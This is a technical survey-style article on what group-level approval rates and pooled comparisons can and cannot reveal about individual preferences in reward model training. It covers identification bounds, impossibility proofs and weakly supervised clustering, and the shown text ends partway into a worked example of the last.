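# Inferring individual preferences from group-level ratings in reward model training

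## Reward models, group averages and four things one might want to recover

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the responses of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model. Developers train the reward model on human feedback, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually each piece of feedback comes from one person, who rated a response or chose between two. Sometimes, though, the developer has only averages, such as the share of users in each country who approved of an answer, or the approval rate for each deployment of a product. Very different sets of people can produce the same 60% approval rate. Researchers in statistics studied how much such averages reveal about individuals, and under which assumptions, long before reward models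 existed, using election returns and census tables. Most of the theory comes from that work, and it carries over to reward models only by argument.

### Training on ratings and on comparisons

One way to train a reward model is by regression. Annotators rate single responses on a scale, and the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-training work with scales ranging from 3 to 19 points.

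The other way uses comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Training looks for the $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options.

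The two methods perform almost equally well on benchmarks. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same responses and trained models on each. On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, one better and one worse, the model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7.

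The difference shows when raters disagree. Neither method has a term for who gave the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that least-squares regression converges to the average utility across people, while Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives when someone from the rater pool compares them.

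Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families, say 80%. The developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that high-income users get 1 unit of value from seeing other content and nothing from the grant page, while low-income users get 10 units from the grant page and nothing from other content. Other content wins 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. But the grant page has the higher average utility across the same users, at 2 units against 0.8.

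A reward model therefore already aggregates, even when each label comes from a single rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result of pooling comparisons as a single score that reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference". Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference-based training implicitly fits the "average" human preference and so treats variation between people as noise. A developer who kept the rater IDs could still go back to each rater's answers and start again, but this is impossible when the data contain only averages.

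### Where averaged feedback comes from

The most ordinary source is merging several raters' answers into one label. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues took the mean of the three answers closest to one another and rounded it. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three answers differed by more than two points. They also excluded from training the 22% of samples whose rounded mean was zero. If two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the mean is −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair is excluded.

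These steps raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because they filter out disagreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied much the same procedure to over 40,000 samples and more than 6,400 annotators, reasoning that large disagreement suggests a task is "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something. This is a sensible precaution for a general-purpose reward model, but it removes the cases that are most informative about individual preferences. Each group is also only three people who happened to receive the same task. For the earlier ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor hired about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely worked on the same samples.

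Approval rates over thousands of people have also served as training data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image, title and targeting. The team paired such texts, marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the pairs. A regression model trained on the click rates themselves was worse at ordering similar texts. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those given AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given a model that only imitated curated ads. Averages are therefore enough to train a useful reward model when the goal is itself an average, but they do not show who clicked. A text with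 a 3% click rate would be ranked the same way in its pair whether it appealed faintly to everybody or strongly to a small minority.

A third documented source is federated training, in which the data stay with the participants and a central server receives only the results of local computation. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), each participant is a group, such as a country. The server sends out the chatbot's answers, every group returns a reward for each answer rather than its raw preferences, and the server combines the rewards by mean, minimum, maximum or an adaptive weighting. The follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), extends this to demographic groups within one country.

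These experiments also use country-level results from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which give the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. A small model predicts those shares, and the group's reward measures how close the chatbot's output is to the prediction. No survey respondent rated a chatbot's response, so the "group-level reward" in this work is further removed from individual people than an average of their ratings would be.

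The remaining source is privacy-preserving reporting, though its application to reward models is a guess. Apple and Google have built systems that tell advertisers how many purchases followed a campaign without identifying the buyers. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) cite these systems in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* as a practical reason to study averaged labels. A chatbot company could similarly publish thumbs-up rates by region or by customer, giving up detail to protect privacy. The closest work in language-model training is *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (2025), which treats private feedback from users' devices as a preference ranking. But its purpose is to generate synthetic text, and the ranking does not express anyone's approval of a response.

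### Bags, districts and what the analyst can see

Some notation helps from here on. Person $i$ belongs to group $g$, which has $N_g$ members, and gives an answer about item $j$ (a response to rate or a pair to compare). Write $y_{ij}=1$ if the person approves and $y_{ij}=0$ if not. The group average is

$$p_g=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} y_{ij},$$

or $p_{gj}$ where several items are in play.

Machine-learning researchers call a set of examples a bag when they know only its average label. Learning from label proportions (LLP) means using such bags to train a predictor of individual labels. Busa-Fekete and colleagues study a version in which examples are grouped into bags at random. The learner is given the features of every example and the fraction of positive labels in each bag, and it is judged by how accurately it predicts the labels of single examples.

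In reward modelling, a "single example" could be a person, a response, or a person together with a response. A theorem about single examples applies to individual people only if the features describe those people. If the features describe only the response, a perfect LLP method recovers what an ordinary reward model would have learned from separate labels, which is how people on average rate that sort of response, and it recovers nothing about any particular rater.

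Ecological inference starts from less. The analyst knows the make-up of each group and the group's average outcome, but not which member gave which answer, and wants to know how the outcome varies with people's characteristics. The usual examples are pollution exposure by income from ZIP-code averages, and voting by race from precinct returns. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, set out the difficulty with what the field calls the accounting identity. If $s_{gx}$ is the share of group $g$ with characteristic $x$, and $m_{gx}$ is the average outcome among those people, then

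$$p_g=\sum_x s_{gx}\,m_{gx}.$$

Each group gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are characteristics. If 60% of users in a chatbot deployment are novices, 40% are experts, and half of all users approve, then $0.6\,m_{\text{nov}}+0.4\,m_{\text{exp}}=0.5$, where $m_{\text{nov}}$ and $m_{\text{exp}}$ are the approval rates among novices and experts. Approval could be anywhere from 17% to 83% among novices and from 0% to 100% among experts.

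A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. It is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to one. The novices' approval rate is partially identified. Surveying ten times as many users in the same deployment would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range of possible novice rates. An assumption that ties groups together can narrow that range. If novices approve at the same rate in every deployment, and experts do too, then adding a second deployment with 20% novices and 70% approval lets us calculate that 30% of novices and 80% of experts approve. If the assumption is false, the same calculation still produces two exact rates, but they may be wrong.

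The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading a pattern among groups as a pattern among individuals without any such assumption. The classic example comes from a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, who used data from the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later corrected to −0.46), but among individuals the correlation was +0.12. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. Someone could make the same mistake with a chatbot by seeing that deployments with many experts have high approval and concluding that experts like the chatbot. The customers running those deployments may have configured it better. Some practitioners are wary enough of this mistake to refuse all inference from aggregate data, according to *The Role of Confounders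 and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026). That seems too strict, but it is the right default until someone has stated an assumption.

How much an analyst can recover depends heavily on what other data accompany $p_g$. The most favourable case is a record for each individual with only the label missing. Wager, Blocker and Cardin (2013) use data of this kind in *Weakly supervised clustering*. They observe how each searcher behaved after clicking on a result and know roughly what share of clicks on each result were satisfied. They then classify each click as satisfied or unsatisfied so that the resulting shares match the known ones.

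| What the analyst sees besides $p_g$ | Usual name of the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each person or click | LLP; weakly supervised clustering | A log of searchers' behaviour, with a satisfaction rate per search result |
| Only the group's composition | Ecological inference | Precinct returns beside census shares by race |
| Neither | No settled name | The click-through rate of an ad text |

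Most of the documented reward-model cases are in the bottom row. A merged HelpSteer label does not describe the three people behind it, and Meta's reward model scores a text without information about its viewers. The federated experiments are a little higher because a census could supply a country's composition, although the training does not use one.

### Four targets

"Individual preferences" can mean several things, and we can learn little about the others from results about one of them. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the probability that person $i$ would approve of item $j$ on a new occasion. This probability is 0 or 1 if the person has a firm view of the item, and somewhere in between if they waver.

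The most modest target is the conditional mean, $m_j(x)=E[\theta_{ij}\mid x_i=x]$, the average preference of people who share characteristics $x$, such as nurses under 35. This is still an average, though over a narrower set of people than the groups for which data exist. If we know only $x$ about someone, $m_j(x)$ is the guess at their preference that minimizes expected squared error.

The type mixture is the set of preference types in a population together with the share of people who hold each. If type $t$ has share $\pi_t$ and approves of item $j$ with probability $\theta_{tj}$, the population average is $\sum_t \pi_t\theta_{tj}$, and many different mixtures give the same average. An approval rate of 60% fits both a population in which everyone approves six times out of ten and one in which 60% always approve and 40% never do. The second population shows persistent disagreement, meaning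 stable differences between people, with no noise. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that might both have 60% approval, while a finer scale would show opinions on abortion clustered at the extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle. Seeing this difference requires the spread of answers on the finer scale, which their mean does not give.

The third target is a particular person's preference on one item, $\theta_{ij}$, including whatever their observed characteristics fail to predict. A type mixture does not provide this, because it does not identify who belongs to which type. Suppose 60% of nurses under 35 firmly approve of a response and the rest firmly reject it. An analyst who knows the conditional mean exactly will guess "approves" for every one of them and be wrong about 40% of the time, and more data of the same kind will not reduce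 that error.

The most demanding target is one person's preferences across items, the whole list $(\theta_{i1},\theta_{i2},\dots)$. Suppose half of all users like terse answers and half like answers with jokes. Both averages are 50% whether these are the same users or opposite halves of the population, but a chatbot that adapts to its user has to know which. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a direct method, which estimates a reward model for each person from that person's own comparisons and only then aggregates the models. The paper warns that one person's data may be too sparse for this. Averaged feedback does not contain such individual data at all.

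The other three targets and the group averages can all be computed by aggregating every person's preferences across items. Inference in the other direction requires extra information or an assumption, as several impossibility proofs make precise. Neither the conditional mean nor the type mixture is clearly harder to recover. The conditional mean gives information about an identifiable person but not about how much opinions vary among similar people, whereas a type mixture describes that variation without identifying individuals.

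### What pluralistic alignment would need

One reason to care which target the data can support is pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect the variety of human values instead of a single average. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a requested perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

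The distributional form requires the least from the data because its target is already a group average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write its goal as $P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$, meaning that the model's answer shares for question $x$ should match those of the humans in group $g$. If 50% of a city's residents want more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change, those shares are the target. Such averages are not enough when the claim concerns a smaller group than the data describe. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size who choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps the two. The model correctly predicts a 50% share for each option overall, but its probability for option A is off by 0.6 in each group, an error that can only be detected with the conditional mean.

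The Overton form requires a list of the views that have real support, and only a rough estimate of how many people hold each. On a multiple-choice question, the share of people choosing each option supplies this list. A mean score does not, because an average of 3 on a five-point scale may come from unanimous 3s or from equal numbers of 1s and 5s. If a "view" is an outlook expressed across many questions, the list is the set of types in a type mixture, and the shares are needed only to decide which types are common enough to include.

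Steerable pluralism can involve steering a model towards a demographic group or towards one user. Steering towards a group requires at least the group's conditional mean, and also the spread of its answers if members disagree. Steering towards one user requires that person's preferences, normally across items. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring problem because a model can match a population well and still respond badly to any particular user. Wu and Bodhwani's separation is more useful for asking what averages can reveal. Under the broader definition, a developer who had recovered only the average preference of nurses under 35 could claim steerable pluralism and seem to promise personalization to each nurse.

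## Proofs that group averages leave individual preferences undetermined

If six people in a group of ten approve of a chatbot's response, the group average is 60%. The average would be the same whichever six people approved, and there are 210 ways to choose six people from ten. For a group of 100 with 60 approvals, there are more than $10^{28}$ ways. The average determines each person's answer only when it is 0% or 100%.

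This argument needs no assumption about how people form preferences, and it applies to several of the targets. If a novice and an expert trade differing answers, the overall average stays the same but the approval rates among novices and experts change, so the average doesn't determine these conditional means. If two novices trade differing answers, both rates stay the same, but each person's preference changes. If they trade answers on only one item, the average for every item stays the same, but each person now has a different combination of preferences.

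### How far averages narrow the possibilities

Averages do rule some things out. Suppose 60% of a group prefer response A to B, and 60% prefer C to D. The 40% who do not prefer A and the 40% who do not prefer C make up at most 80% of the group, so at least 20% hold both preferences. At most 60% can hold both, because only 60% hold either one. For any two preferences with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share holding both satisfies

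$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\; p_{\text{both}}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;p_2).$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds, and every value between them is possible. In the example, the correlation between the two preferences can be anywhere from −0.67 to 1, so the averages do not determine whether people who prefer A are more or less likely than others to prefer C. With a third preference held by 60%, it is even possible that nobody holds all three, and a chatbot that adapts to its user would have to combine many more preferences than that.

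Similar reasoning limits conditional means. In the earlier deployment with 60% novices and 50% approval overall, the novices' rate is highest if no expert approves ($0.5/0.6$, or 83.3%) and lowest if every expert does ($0.1/0.6$, or 16.7%). In general, if a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of a group with average $p$, the subgroup's own average $m$ satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{p-(1-s)}{s}\right)\;\le\; m\;\le\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{p}{s}\right).$$

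The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published these bounds in 1953. The bounds require only the proportions $s$ and $p$, and no assumptions about behaviour. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends them to variables that can take any value between 0 and 1, which would cover ratings rescaled to that range.

The Duncan–Davis bounds are tight for the majority when a group is nearly uniform. If 95% of users are novices and 90% of all users approve, the novices' approval rate lies between 89.5% and 94.7%, but the experts' rate could be anything. Most real groups are more mixed, and *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) notes that the intervals are frequently wide. Added assumptions can narrow them. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) collected 459 datasets in which the true individual-level answer was known, and assumed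 that a subgroup's rate varies linearly with the make-up of its precinct. In the real datasets that met their criteria, this narrowed the bounds by about 45% on average, and the narrower intervals still contained the truth more than 97% of the time. The same reduction would narrow a 67-point interval for novices to about 37 points.

Often the analyst knows even less about a group's composition. Published statistics may give the share of novices and the share of people under 35, but not the share who are both. For this case, Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, finds the lowest and highest possible values of the quantity of interest across every combination of characteristics and outcomes that fits the published figures. The method assumes that outcomes have known limits, that there are finitely many groups and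 types of people, and that each type makes up at least some known minimum share of the population.

Moon applied this to 2019 exam results in Rhode Island to estimate the gap in pass rates between white and non-white students with the same economic and English-learner status. For mathematics, among students who were neither economically disadvantaged nor learning English, the gap could be anywhere from −97.4 to +89.7 percentage points. For every other combination, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100, which covers every possible value. Assuming that disadvantaged students pass less often in every county only raised the lower bound of −97.4 to −90.9. A much stronger assumption, that similar students pass at the same rate in every county, was inconsistent with the data. Aggregate data can therefore sometimes rule out an assumption even when they leave the gap undetermined. Moon merged the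 school districts into four counties to keep the computation manageable. District data could only have narrowed the intervals, though nobody knows by how much.

Moon also argues that, without further restrictions, aggregate data never identify the sign of such a gap, because the data always fit the possibility that everyone in a group has the group's average outcome. This is correct for a gap within one group but too strong for a whole population. If one deployment contains only novices, 30% of whom approve, and another contains only experts, 80% of whom approve, then experts approve more often by exactly 50 percentage points, but group averages can leave the gap undetermined when deployments mix novices and experts.

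### Three populations behind the same 50–50 split

So far, each answer has counted as a person's true preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota drop this simplification in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) and study preference data for AI training directly. They ask what a split vote can show about why it split.

In their model, each annotator has a stable type $z$. When asked to compare A with B, a person either prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0), perhaps because the two seem tied or impossible to compare. Let $m(z)$ be the average score for type $z$, and $a(z)$ the probability that this type has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

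- the overall lean, $\mu=E[m(z)]$, which runs from −1 to 1;
- persistent disagreement, $\tau=\mathrm{Var}(m(z))$, which measures how much the types differ from one another;
- the non-binary share, $\alpha=E[a(z)]$, which is how often people have no strict preference.

The annotation form requires a choice, so a person with no preference flips a fair coin. The coin flips add equally to both sides, so the share of people who choose A is $(1+\mu)/2$. A 60% share means $\mu=0.2$. Since $\tau$ and $\alpha$ do not appear in this formula, they can change without affecting the data.

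They cannot take just any values, however. A type that has no preference with probability $a(z)$ can lean by at most $1-a(z)$ in either direction. Averaging over types gives $|\mu|\le 1-\alpha$. Because $m(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the average of $m(z)^2$ is also at most $1-\alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ turns that average into a variance. The feasible region is therefore

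$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every point in this region is possible. A population with a single type has $\tau=0$. A population in which each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference reaches the largest $\tau$ allowed. Mixing these two populations produces every value of $\tau$ in between.

For a 50–50 split, where $\mu=0$, the corners of the region are three very different populations:

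| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring A half the time | 0 | 0 | Average out the noise |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask for more detail, or abstain |

A 60% majority for A is just as ambiguous. It could come from either the firm or the wavering population described earlier, or from one in which 20% firmly support A and the other 80% have no preference and choose at random.

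Therefore, no statistical test on anonymous binary answers can separate such populations. Two such populations produce data with the same distribution, so a test that must choose between them picks the wavering population with the same probability $q$ whichever one produced the data. Its error rate is $1-q$ if people are wavering and $q$ if they are not, and at least one of these is 50% or more, however many answers are collected. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only anonymous choices stayed near chance when selecting among the three responses in the table.

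The proof assumes stable types, one unlinked answer per person and the fair coin, but not the Bradley–Terry model or even that people have rewards. The fair coin is a favorable assumption, because if undecided people tend to click on whichever response comes first, even $\mu$ is confounded with $\alpha$. Repeated answers from the same person would reveal $\tau$, and an option to abstain would reveal $\alpha$. Even a known $\tau$ would need interpretation, since stable disagreement can come from different readings of the instructions as well as from different values.

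Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to detect signs of mixed criteria in anonymous comparisons, which appears to conflict with the theorem but does not. They trained models to output a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, then calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. With one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for comparisons judged on helpfulness, 0.77 for comparisons judged on harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two sets pooled. The lower pooled value was a sign that the data mixed two criteria, even though the comparisons were not labeled by criterion. But this version assumes that the scores follow normal distributions, and the team's definition of hidden context includes one person's random errors. A low $r^2$ therefore shows that choices are hard to predict from the responses, but not whether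 the cause is disagreement between people or noise within each person's choices.

### When the developer knows the group

Saravanan and colleagues consider completely anonymous answers. A developer with group averages knows which group each average describes, but the answers within each group are still anonymous. An average of 60% in a group of 1,000 contains the same information as an unlabelled list of 600 votes for A and 400 for B. The theorem therefore applies to each group separately, with a lean of $\mu_g=2p_g-1$.

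What the group labels add is information about differences between groups. The law of total variance splits persistent disagreement into two parts:

$$\tau=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_g)+E[\tau_g],$$

where $\tau_g$ is the persistent disagreement inside group $g$. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, and that 80% of one and 20% of the other choose A. The overall split is 50–50, as before. But the leans are 0.6 and −0.6, so the part due to differences between groups is 0.36. This rules out a population in which everyone wavers equally, and also one in which nobody has a preference.

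The disagreement inside each group could still be anything from 0 to 0.64. At 0, every member of the 80% group prefers A eight times out of ten. At 0.64, four-fifths of the members always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In both cases, the best guess about any member is A, and it is wrong 20% of the time. A developer who knew which members prefer B could avoid these errors at 0.64, but nobody could avoid them at 0, because each member's own preference varies.

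The calculation also needs groups large enough that chance doesn't explain the gap between them. The three-person groups behind a merged HelpSteer2-Preference label are far too small, because three people who chose by coin flip would all agree a quarter of the time.

### Why even the average reward is out of reach

Average choices are not enough even for a developer who only wants the average reward of each response across all users. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice probability flattens out as the reward difference grows, so the average of many people's choices does not determine the average of their rewards.

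Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that group averages leave individual preferences undetermined by comparing a united population with a divided one. In the united population, everyone's reward for response $b$ is higher than for $a$ by $\log 2$, about 0.69, so $b$ wins two-thirds of comparisons. In the divided population, half the people strongly prefer $b$ and the other half mildly prefer $a$. In one version, the first half put $b$ ahead by 4.61 and choose it 99% of the time, while the second half put $a$ ahead by 0.65 and choose $b$ 34% of the time. Response $b$ again wins two-thirds of comparisons, but its average lead is now 1.98. Strengthening the first half's preference, and slightly adjusting the second half's, can raise the average lead without limit while the win rate stays at two-thirds.

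This leaves the size of the lead undetermined. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that without information about the annotators, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking of responses by average reward, so the order is undetermined too. They give several proofs under different assumptions.

One of them builds on the same idea as Procaccia and colleagues, and the two populations above illustrate it. Suppose half the raters come from the united population and half from the divided population, but with $a$ and $b$ swapped in the divided half, so that its enthusiasts favour $a$. The united half choose $b$ two-thirds of the time and the divided half choose $a$ two-thirds of the time, so the pooled result is 50–50. Yet $a$ has the higher average reward, by $(1.98-0.69)/2\approx 0.64$. If we swap $a$ and $b$ in both halves,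 the data are still 50–50, but $b$ has the higher average reward by 0.64. Even unlimited comparisons therefore could not determine which response is better on average.

Shirali and colleagues extend the construction to more than two responses by mixing over every possible ordering of the responses, so that every pair splits 50–50 while one response has the highest average reward. This proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model and needs many types of people, twelve for three responses, so it does not necessarily rule out results that assume only a few types. Procaccia and colleagues likewise note that their theorem does not contradict earlier positive results that require enough alternatives.

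Another of the proofs works for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with reward differences:

1. Start with any population and its ranking of the responses by average reward.
2. Multiply everyone's rewards by 100, shrink these people to 1% of the population, and fill the other 99% with people who are indifferent between all responses. The average reward of each response is exactly what it was.
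3. Almost all comparisons are now coin flips, so every win rate lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. A larger multiplier brings the win rates as close to 50% as desired.
4. An algorithm that beats chance for every population must therefore produce the original ranking with better-than-chance probability even when its data are pure coin flips. But the same argument applies to every other ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings, and six probabilities cannot all exceed one-sixth.

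This version assumes that rewards can be arbitrarily strong, so it would fail if rewards were capped. The proof with pooled populations would still hold, because it does not need extreme rewards. This version also requires the algorithm to succeed with a sample size that may depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary between people.

Most practical methods minimise a sum of losses over separate anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that no estimator of this kind can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary across people.

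How much this matters depends on whether the average reward is a sensible target. Averaging rewards assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and Shirali and colleagues accept that in some cases it may be better to define the objective by choice probabilities. A developer who does so can read the target directly from $p_g$. The proofs also concern choices, not ratings. If people all use a rating scale in the same way, the mean rating is the average reward.

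Group labels remove the obstacle only if all members of a group have identical rewards, which is a strong assumption. The developer can then work backwards from each group's win rates to its rewards and average across groups. Shirali and colleagues do something similar with survey data when they treat Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning as three types. Without that assumption, the members of a group in which $b$ wins two-thirds of comparisons could have the same rewards or different ones, and the same impossibility result applies within the group.

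### What a reward model learns instead

Standard training still produces a reward for every response, so it must recover something from the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the comparisons, without assuming that true rewards exist. They show that the comparisons encode only the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that one response beats the other. For data from a single group, this probability is the group average for that pair.

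The Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities only if the odds multiply. If $a$ beats $b$ by 2 to 1 and $b$ beats $c$ by 3 to 1, then $a$ must beat $c$ by 6 to 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that even when each person in a pool follows the model, the pool as a whole may not. When the probabilities do not fit, training selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Pukdee and colleagues assume only that the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, but their result describes the pool and not the individuals in it.

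The resulting ranking is by Borda count, or average win rate. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward function flexible enough to give any response any score. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths:

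| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, and only type C readers like it best, by a small margin. It still has the highest win rate, so training ranks it first. The Bradley–Terry model fits these win rates perfectly by giving the medium summary a lead of about 0.013. A good fit is therefore not evidence that people agree, since a developer who checked it would find no sign that two-thirds of readers have strong and opposite preferences.

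Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that shows why Borda counts ignore strength of preference. If each person always chooses the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile among each person's own valuations. Someone who finds a response disastrous therefore counts the same as someone who finds it slightly worse than the rest, because both rank it last. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because users differ far more over the grant page than over other content.

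The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, $a$ has the highest Borda count of three responses. Adding an exact copy of $c$ makes $b$ the winner without any change in preferences, because $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time and $a$ beats it only 45% of the time. Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals with real opinions when they estimated rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 Pew survey questions and varied how often each answer option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. On a question about buying an electric vehicle, the option with the highest Borda count was no political group's favourite, and another option came top under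 a slightly different mix of comparisons.

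## Conditions under which weakly supervised clustering recovers hidden satisfaction

The impossibility proofs apply to data that contain only answers and group labels. Many companies also log what each user did, which can change what we can infer from the averages. If most users in well-rated deployments thank the chatbot and most users in badly rated ones leave without saying anything, thanks are probably a sign of satisfaction. Wager and colleagues built a statistical model on this idea for an internet company with behavioural records of millions of clicks. They studied search clicks and votes, and later theorists tested related methods on images and tabular records, so the case for applying the theory to reward models rests only on argument.

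### Behaviour as a sign of satisfaction

In the model, each search result $g$ has a quality that determines the probability $p_g$ that a visitor is satisfied. Satisfaction is a hidden variable $Z$, equal to 1 for a satisfied visitor and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Each visitor shows some behaviour $X$, such as returning to the search page at once. A satisfied visitor shows behaviour $k$ with probability $w_1(k)$, and a dissatisfied one with probability $w_0(k)$. The company's analysts combined three features of each click into 30 possible behaviours.

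The key assumption is that behaviour depends on the group only through satisfaction. A bad page can make more people return to the search page, but only by leaving more of them dissatisfied. Once we know whether a visitor was satisfied, knowing which page they visited doesn't help predict what they did.

The known shares tie the hidden classes to satisfaction. An ordinary clustering algorithm, which sorts clicks by similarity alone, might instead separate hurried visitors from leisurely ones, or energetic visitors from tired ones. Wager and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated search results that satisfied 80%, 60% and 10% of visitors. A standard algorithm split the clicks along a line roughly at right angles to the correct one. Requiring most clicks on the 80% result to fall in one class, and most clicks on the 10% result to fall in the other, rules out such a split.

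### Solving for behaviour from two groups

Among all members of group $g$, the share who show behaviour $k$ is

$$P(X=k\mid g)=p_g\,w_1(k)+(1-p_g)\,w_0(k).$$

This is the accounting identity from ecological inference, with satisfied and dissatisfied users in place of novices and experts, and a behaviour as the outcome. Under the key assumption, $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the same in every group, so two groups give two equations in two unknowns.

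Suppose a chatbot company knows from surveys that 80% of its users are satisfied in one country and 20% in another. In the high-satisfaction country 30% of users leave without thanking the chatbot, and in the low-satisfaction country 60% do. Then

$$0.30=0.8\,w_1+0.2\,w_0,\qquad 0.60=0.2\,w_1+0.8\,w_0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $w_0$ exceeds $w_1$ by 0.5, and substituting this back gives $w_1=0.2$ and $w_0=0.7$. The company has worked out that one in five satisfied users and seven in ten dissatisfied users leave without thanks, even though it has not learned whether any particular user was satisfied.

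Bayes' rule turns these rates into a probability of satisfaction. If $\pi$ is the share of satisfied users in the population of interest, then

$$P(Z=1\mid X=k)=\frac{\pi\,w_1(k)}{\pi\,w_1(k)+(1-\pi)\,w_0(k)}.$$

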